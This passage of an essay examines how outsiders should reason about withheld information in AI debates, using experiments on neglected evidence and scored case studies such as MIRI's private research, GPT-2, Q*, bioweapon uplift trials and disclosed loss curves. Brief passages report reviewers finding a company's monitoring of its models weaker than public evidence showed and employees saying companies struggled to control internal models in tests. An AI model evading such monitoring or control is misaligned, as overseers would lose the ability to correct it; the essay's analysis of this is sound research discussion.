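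A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, each equally likely on every draw, and participants had to estimate the average of the six. They saw one number first and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on their side of 100, adding some from the other side only when necessary to show at least three. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. Anyone who guessed "above" could therefore work out that each hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average.

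In one round, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, and two numbers stayed hidden. The average of the visible numbers is 130. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives the correct estimate, 110. A control group saw the same four numbers with two 70s added on the screen, so it had the same information without having to infer anything. The median estimate was 110 in the control group and 120 in the other group.

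Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 means a full correction and 1 means that the person averaged only the numbers on the screen. Over eight rounds, having to infer the hidden numbers raised average neglect by between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the statistical method. But participants were split, with about 60% of those in the main filtered versions best described as either correcting fully or not at all.

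Feedback didn't help. Participants who had done six rounds, and had learned the right answer after each, neglected the hidden numbers as much as everybody else. This is more discouraging than the result of the disclosure game described earlier, in which repeated feedback made people more suspicious of silence.

Participants seem not to have thought of the hidden numbers at all. When Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, without making the hidden ones harder to infer, people neglected the hidden ones more. An on-screen reminder to consider the numbers they couldn't see cut neglect by about half. People reading a long technical report on an AI model also have a lot to process, so they could easily make the same mistake.

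*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of this neglect in an investment game where people learned from how other people's investments turned out. The neglect did more damage when the other investors were more sophisticated. That makes sense if skilled investors avoid bad projects, since a newcomer then sees mostly successes and concludes that projects in general are good. Similarly, an AI company with a skilled communications team could mislead readers more than one with a clumsy team, without saying anything false.

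Both experiments used filters that skewed the evidence in one direction. Neither measured how often people correct too much, or correct only for the filters that suit them.

### What a holder can reveal cheaply

People who know what is missing could make this correction much easier without publishing anything dangerous. In the 2019 argument over secret reasons for short timelines, a commenter suggested that researchers publish their probabilities and say what percentage of their reasoning was technical detail they wouldn't share. They could then explain the rest, such as historical comparisons, in public.

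Percentages of reasoning are a little vague, and publishing two probabilities may be simpler. The insider in the earlier double-counting example could say, "I would give this 33% on the public evidence alone, and I give it 60% on everything I know." Outsiders could then work out that the secret evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they also knew that the insider had started at 20%, they could calculate that about 61% of the change in the odds came from the secret evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding.

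An outsider who only half trusts the insider can apply part of the ratio. Multiplying the odds by the square root of 3, about 1.7, instead of by 3 would take someone from 33% to about 46% instead of 60%. If the insider's first number is far from the outsider's own estimate, they disagree about material that both can read, and they can discuss that openly before anyone brings up secret information.

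Rivals could learn very little about how to build anything from the two numbers. But if a laboratory's second number jumped from 60% to 90% in a month, rivals would guess that it had found something, and that might encourage them to look for it too. Publishing the numbers every six months, rounded to the nearest ten points, would reduce this risk.

A bigger problem is that numbers are easy to make up. An evaluator who has seen the secret material could publish a second pair of probabilities, which would be harder to dismiss. An organisation could also put its secret reasons in a dated, sealed document and publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would later prove the text hadn't changed. This would stop the organisation from inventing better reasons afterwards, though it wouldn't show that the original ones were good.

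People with reassuring secrets can do the same. A company could say that it sees a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability based on public evidence alone, and a 10% chance once it includes its private tests.

### Trying several filters

Until holders reveal more, an outsider has to guess the filter. The honest way to do this is to try several and see how much the answer changes:

1. Choose one question, such as when powerful AI will arrive or whether a particular safeguard works.
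2. List the distinct published arguments on each side and judge roughly how strong each one is.
3. Describe one filter that a worried person would find plausible and one that a sceptic would find plausible. It's best to ask one of each.
4. Work out the probability under each filter, using any counts or declared probabilities in place of guesses.
5. Report both probabilities and the filters that produced them.

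Suppose the reader who found 8 arguments for a claim and 4 against would have given it a 20% probability before hearing any of them. Suppose also that each argument for the claim multiplies its odds by 1.2, and each argument against divides them by 1.2. The published arguments alone raise the probability to about 34%. Correcting for the worried person's filter gives 16 arguments for and 5 against, which raises it to about 65%. Correcting for the sceptic's filter gives 10 on each side, which leaves it at 20%.

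The estimate is best given as a range, from 20% to 65%. That is enough to conclude that the claim has at least a 10% chance of being true, which may be enough to justify some precautions, but not to conclude whether the claim is more likely true than false, because the two filters put the probability on opposite sides of 50%.

It also helps to ask what sort of filter would overturn a conclusion. If people publish 80% of the arguments for the claim, the probability falls below 10% only if they publish less than about 28% of the arguments against it. A sceptic who thinks the true figure is under 10% can then try to show that people publish reassuring arguments only about a third as often as alarming ones, which is a much more definite claim to argue about than whether the debate is biased.

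The range is only as reliable as the filters used to calculate it. If the worried person halved both publication rates, to 25% and 40%, the totals would be 32 and 10. These are in the same proportion as before, but the probability would rise from 65% to about 93%, because the calculation treats every hidden argument as new and independent evidence. Many hidden arguments probably repeat one another or repeat published ones, which is a reason to distrust any estimate that depends on a large number of them.

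Someone could widen the set of assumed filters until the range ran from 1% to 99%, and for some questions no honest person could rule those filters out. Once the range includes both answers to the question, more arithmetic with the same published arguments won't settle it. At that point, it is more useful to look for a count, a declared probability or an independent test that would rule out some of the filters.

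## Checking the estimate against withheld material that later came out

When withheld material comes out, outsiders can compare it with their guesses. To do this, they need to know what the holder withheld, what people inferred at the time, and what emerged. They can then judge whether the disclosure made the case for AI risk stronger or weaker than the public case had been, and whether it did so on timing, danger or safeguards. An alarming disclosure can still weaken the case if people had expected something worse.

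### MIRI's private programme

MIRI's staff justified its 2018 secrecy policy partly on grounds of speed and focus. Under the policy, outsiders could imagine almost anything about the withheld research. Depending on their fears and hopes, they could suppose that MIRI had found a route to powerful AI or that it was close to making such AI safe.

MIRI's end-of-year update (2020) contradicted both guesses. Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed." Its goal was to develop practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train nearly all modern AI. He didn't know whether his team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed. Some of his colleagues still hoped to rescue the research.

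The failure of MIRI's programme made the risk case a little stronger on safeguards, because it removed a possible source of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider had given the programme a 20% chance of success and thought success would cut the danger from powerful AI from 10% to 5%. Their estimate of the danger was 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10%, or 9%, and news of the failure should have raised it to 10%. The rise is small because the outsider already thought success was unlikely. MIRI had admitted in December 2019 that its concrete results were disappointing. Its leaders also remained pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals, so they didn't give up on the programme because they had found a better one.

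The disclosure weakened the timing argument of anyone who had imagined a secret recipe in the withheld work. The project was meant to avoid the method that has since produced the leading AI systems, so it can't have been an early glimpse of them.

MIRI also warned that its public work was generally "unrepresentative" of its research. That year's publications included a mathematical framework for describing an agent and its surroundings, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may be something the reasoner hasn't considered, and a survey of 11 proposals for building safe AI. An outsider who assumed that each publication represented several similar unpublished ones would have missed the project that MIRI's leaders cared about most.

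### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but released only a version about a twelfth of the full size, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Some newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release, while many AI researchers suspected a publicity stunt.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. By then, two computer scientists who had recently finished their master's degrees had built and published a copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was only weak evidence of safety at first, since it's hard to trace spam to a particular model. But seven years have passed without anybody tracing a disaster to GPT-2, so the disclosure weakened the case that the model was dangerous.

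It was a mistake to infer from the secrecy that OpenAI knew the model was dangerous. That doesn't mean OpenAI was wrong to hold the model back, and the company said at the time that it wasn't sure about the decision.

The important evidence about timing had been public from the start. The GPT-2 paper showed that larger versions kept performing better, and that even the largest had not learned everything it could from its training data. In 2020 OpenAI built GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger and much more capable. A careful reader could learn more about the next few years from the paper's charts in February 2019 than from the full model released that November.

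### The Q* rumours

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reuters reported that before the dismissal some researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. It also described a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve grade-school-level maths problems. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

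Outsiders had very little information and drew very different conclusions. Some guessed from the name that OpenAI had combined two well-known techniques, one for learning from rewards and one for searching through possible solutions. Others thought OpenAI had already built AI as capable as a person. Sceptics pointed out that being able to do grade-school maths did not make a system much of a threat to humanity.

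In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained with rewards to reason at length before answering. Reuters had reported that summer that this line of work was previously known as Q*. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model.

The believers were therefore right that OpenAI had found something important, and the case on timing became stronger. One measure of how much stronger is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into a single score. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a discussion thread still running in late 2026, the best score began rising about twice as fast around the time reasoning models appeared.

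But nobody had secretly built a machine as capable as a person, and outsiders still don't know whether the letter existed. Someone who had believed the whole rumour would have been right to expect a shorter timeline than the old public evidence suggested, but would have shortened it too much.

### AI and biological weapons

In 2023 Anthropic said it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. It published the general conclusion but not the models' alarming answers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate that AI could already supply some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably, and that within two or three years it might supply many more.

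Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most claims about AI. Even so, one commenter in an online debate about such evidence argued that an organisation seeking new laws on the basis of secret information should be beyond reproach in everything it makes public. The commenter added that it should pay trusted critics to work with it, since it could have a dangerous example and still misread it. Another commenter replied that democracies often base laws about nuclear secrets or spying on what intelligence agencies know. That commenter also broke the argument for one proposed law into four steps, and thought that only one of them, the claim that AI models without safeguards would soon be able to help with such an attack, depended on hazardous information. Anyone could debate the other three publicly.

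Published trials have since tested that step, although they didn't reveal Anthropic's original evidence:

- In January 2024 RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and plans that teams wrote with only the internet.
- The same month, OpenAI reported a trial with 100 people, half of them experts with doctorates and half of them students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of their answers by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Both gains were small enough to be due to chance.
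- In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a weapons-planning task as people with only the internet. It introduced stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous.
- In early 2026 the nonprofit Active Site reported a trial in which 153 novices did real laboratory work, using models from mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5% of those with AI finished the main set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it.

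These trials weaken the case that the models of 2023 were dangerous. Anyone who inferred from Anthropic's secrecy that those models could guide a beginner to a weapon was probably wrong. Amodei's forecast was more accurate, because by 2025 AI was clearly improving people's written plans, even if novices in a laboratory gained little. The models in these trials are much weaker than the ones companies have now, so the results provide very little evidence about the danger today.

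### OpenAI opens its records

AI companies have long kept their *pretraining loss* secret. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to answer questions or carry out tasks. The loss measures how badly it predicts. For example, you give the model "I really like," look up the probability it gave to the actual next word, "chocolate," and take the negative logarithm (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The loss is the average of these numbers over a large body of text, so lower is better.

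By 2025 many outsiders believed that pretraining had reached a plateau and that progress now depended on other kinds of training. Raschka had been arguing that pretraining hadn't plateaued. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record (loss can also be expressed as perplexity) from GPT-3.5 onwards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026). He acknowledged that the numbers would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

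*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the record for METR. The record shows how well each of 13 models predicts unseen code from OpenAI's own files. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

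Raschka took this as support for his view, and it mostly was. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. People who thought OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were nearly right until a few months before the disclosure.

If OpenAI had published its loss record at the end of 2025, readers would have seen an almost flat line and might well have concluded that powerful AI was further off. They would have been wrong, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them,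 about 0.876, but scored only 137. Someone who had obtained OpenAI's complete loss record during the Q* rumours would have found no sign of the breakthrough in it.

The jump itself is also open to doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that it might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but possible, and noted that OpenAI had tested the models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the older part of the record.

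gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thought that outsiders could mostly have explained the jump from public information. It was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems and used a backlog of ideas and computing power, so the steep part of the line needn't continue. gw didn't claim that this was certainly true, only that it was the explanation to beat.

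If gw is right, the secret record was weaker evidence than it seemed. It would still favour faster progress, but a reader who had followed the public news should have changed their estimate only a little.

### How much computing power Claude needed

Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Nathan Calvin, who had no private information, had already guessed that the passages Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of the company's research speed contained these figures. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this. If he was right, the commercial reason for removing them lasted only about a month, until a competitor published first.

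Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which outsiders had got wrong. They said these included some models that had advanced the frontier, and that many had taken considerably fewer operations.

The forecaster Vladimir Nesov, one of the outsiders who had tried to estimate this, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 series. He revised his estimate in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He had probably misjudged how precisely Anthropic's chips did each calculation, which accounted for part of the gap. He now thought training had needed about 25,000 standard chips rather than the 50,000 he had supposed. He also pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and suspected that Anthropic's largest models had exceeded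 10²⁶.

The news that AI needs less computing power makes the case on timing stronger. If Anthropic reached the same abilities with less computing power than people thought, its methods must have improved faster than they thought. That weakens the reason to expect progress to slow when companies run short of chips or electricity. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), includes McCandlish's warning that progress may speed up further as AI takes over more of the research into better methods, even if companies don't train on a much larger scale.

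The disclosure also makes some safeguards look weaker. Several laws and proposed treaties use computing power to decide which AI models need oversight. According to IT之家, McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June. backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, since smaller, unmonitored groups might become dangerous sooner. Nesov thought this depended on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities need. He estimated that a model as good as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the latest methods.

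McCandlish's statement is fairly credible because it was partly against Anthropic's interest. He said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers. But a reputation for getting more from each chip than competitors do is also flattering to a company.

### What insiders saw

Sometimes withheld material stays unpublished, but people who have seen it report what they think. In October 2026 Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models carried a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. They had read both the public version of Anthropic's report and material left out of it. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

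Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, and the review's findings on safeguards strengthened the risk case. The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to how Anthropic had trained the models.

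Only a month later, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The employees said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to control them in tests. These employees may not be typical, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of leaks.

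Kaplan's charts have since supported the employees' claim about how powerful the models are. Another Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), points out that the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above the best one Anthropic sells. The charts don't show how hard the models are to control. Outsiders have some reason to find the employees more credible now that one of their claims has checked out, but it was the easier one. An employee could be right about how powerful a model is and still overestimate how hard it is to control.

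Outsiders could perhaps have detected some of the hidden acceleration without any leak. METR's November assessment used internal models to show that Anthropic's progress had sped up. nostalgebraist argued that the public scores of Anthropic's released models already showed this, since the pace of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist thought the speedup might just be the gain from reasoning models that OpenAI had seen a year earlier. METR had concluded that a single jump couldn't explain its figures. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump fitted well if progress also became about 1.6 times as fast afterwards. METR couldn't publish most of its data, so readers can't tell which explanation is best.

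### The 2019 argument in hindsight

The 2019 arguments about "The AI Timelines Scam" can now be judged, at least on the speed of progress. Taylor thought the technical arguments for powerful AI arriving soon had little merit. Someone who accepted that view then would have been badly surprised by the progress in almost every year since.

Sarah Constantin, who took part in the discussion, had expected public enthusiasm for AI to collapse and legitimate research to lose its funding. Six years later she returned to say she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects. Whatever their incentives, she wrote, the people promoting AI had been right that the world was underrating it. But she still thought some of them made bad arguments and were too quick to say that machines could match human thought.

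One commenter had cited professors who believed that human-level AI was far away, but their predictions did no better. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, said in 2023 that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so.

More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd published *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

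The last result partly supports Taylor, because company leaders did exaggerate, as you would expect of people who need investors. But an outsider who ignored them because of their incentives and relied on superforecasters would have made a larger mistake in the other direction. Alexander suggested in 2019 that somebody could write an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines, and judging by the last few years, that essay would have been more useful.

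Company leaders also had the most private information, which may have made their forecasts more accurate. But optimism would have had the same effect in a period when almost everyone else was too pessimistic, and Todd's review can't separate the two. Todd, who doesn't run an AI company, was more bullish than most forecasters and still underestimated progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

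Having correctly predicted fast progress is only weak evidence that someone's secret reasons were good. Suppose that 90% of people with good secret reasons in 2019 predicted fast progress, and that 70% of those with bad ones did too, because public arguments or their friends had persuaded them. Learning that one of these people was right then has a likelihood ratio of only 90/70, or about 1.3, in favour of good reasons, which raises a 50% probability to 56%.

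In 2019 there were good public reasons to expect fast progress, including the charts in the GPT-2 paper. In January 2020 Kaplan and several researchers at OpenAI published *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how much language models improve with more data and computing power. MIRI ran the only secret programme whose outcome we know, and it was trying to avoid the methods that later succeeded. Nobody has yet shown that anyone in 2019 privately knew which technologies would combine to produce today's AI.

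Vaniver was right that good arguments for short timelines could go unpublished, as happened with Q*, and that this could mislead a fair-minded reader. Taylor was also right that secrecy left outsiders no good way to tell such arguments from bad ones. Outsiders who sided with the worried insiders got the better forecast, but they could have got it just as easily from the published research.

### Five out of seven

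Enough has come out about seven of these secrets to score them. For each, the table gives the main question and how the risk case changed from the public case shortly before.

| Secret | Main question | Effect on the risk case | What is still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's private programme | Safeguards | Stronger | The research itself |
| The full GPT-2 model | Danger | Weaker | Very little |
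| Q* | Timing | Stronger | Details of the method, and whether the letter existed |
| AI help with biological weapons in 2023 | Danger | Weaker | The original answers |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Timing | Stronger | The data and computing power behind each model |
| Claude's training compute | Timing | Stronger | The exact figures |
| Anthropic's monitoring | Safeguards | Stronger | The examples that the reviewers saw |

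The employees' fears are not in the table, because the tests that frightened them remain secret.

Five of the seven disclosures (71%) strengthened the risk case. If every secret has the same chance of strengthening the case, independently of the others, then five or more of the seven would do so 2.5% of the time when that chance is 29%, and five or fewer would do so 2.5% of the time when it is 96%. The standard 95% interval therefore runs from 29% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether most secrets strengthen the case for AI risk or weaken it.

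The scoring also depends on judgement. Someone who cared mainly about whether MIRI had a recipe for powerful AI would score the MIRI case as "weaker," and with four out of seven the interval would be 18% to 90%. A much longer list would be needed to settle the matter. With 28 cases split in the original proportion, 20 to 8, the interval would exclude an even split.

The seven cases are also not fully independent. Kaplan published in response to Pachocki, in the same argument about how to slow AI down. The loss record and the training compute both concern how quickly companies are improving their methods. Every case except MIRI's comes mostly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and none comes from Google or any company in China.

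The results seem to form a pattern. All three secrets about timing strengthened the case, while both secrets about what a particular model could help people do weakened it. If the two results that weakened the case had fallen at random among the seven cases, the chance of their landing on exactly those two would be 1 in 21. But nobody predicted the pattern beforehand, and with so few cases it's usually possible to find one. It might be worth checking against the next dozen disclosures.

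### Which secrets come out

Disclosed secrets are a censored sample too, and a longer list of them wouldn't solve this deeper problem. Both of the cases that weakened the risk argument may be public partly because they were reassuring. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after watching for misuse and finding little. If criminals had made effective use of the smaller versions, OpenAI might never have released the largest one, and GPT-2 would not be on the list as a danger that didn't materialize. Similarly, researchers can safely publish a biology trial in which AI was no help to novices, but if AI had guided many of them to a dangerous virus, the researchers would have had good reason to withhold at least part of the result.

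Other selection effects make alarming secrets more likely to come out. Reporters had reason to pursue Q* and the frightened employees, and would have been much less interested in an internal project that disappointed everybody. OpenAI published its loss record to support a proposal for limits on AI, just after the line had turned sharply downwards. The same chart would have been a poor argument for urgency a year earlier, though Pachocki's stated reason may be entirely sincere. MIRI had a more ordinary reason to disclose its failure, since it had to explain a change of strategy to its donors and staff.

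Suppose that secrets are evenly split between those that would strengthen the risk case and those that would weaken it, but that half of the strengthening ones come out and only a fifth of the weakening ones do. Disclosed secrets would then split 5 to 2, which matches the actual tally. If weakening secrets are instead twice as likely to come out as strengthening ones, the same tally implies that all secrets split 5 to 1, so about 83% would strengthen the case. An outsider can't determine from the tally which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

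Estimates about old secrets are also easier to check than estimates about new ones. By the time outsiders learned what GPT-2 could do, OpenAI was already working on its successor. The secrets that matter most now concern models that companies finished in the last few months, and these secrets may differ from the ones that have had time to come out.

A fairer test would use secrets that outsiders had listed before anyone knew what they would show. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a good candidate, because the companies haven't named the algorithms. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. Outsiders therefore have better grounds than usual to think the hidden information is true, though they can't tell how serious it is.

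When the details come out, mathematicians will be able to judge how much of the discovery was the work of the AI models, and whether specialists were already close to it. The case on timing will become stronger if the models, with little human help, did something experts had thought was decades away, but it may hardly change if they mainly sped up a known line of attack. Experts will also be able to check the companies' claim that there was no immediate threat to the public. If a competent criminal could have used the method within weeks, that statement was too reassuring, and readers should trust the next one less. Because other people can check mathematics, experts will also be able to say whether publishing the method at once would have helped attackers, which is rarely possible when an organisation says its reasons are too dangerous to share.

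Outsiders can prepare for this by writing down their predictions now. Someone who records a 70% probability that the discovery is more impressive than AI's published results in mathematics will find it harder to claim later that they knew all along. The companies could help by naming a date for publication, perhaps after most users have moved to newer encryption. Otherwise they can choose to publish only if the details make them look careful.
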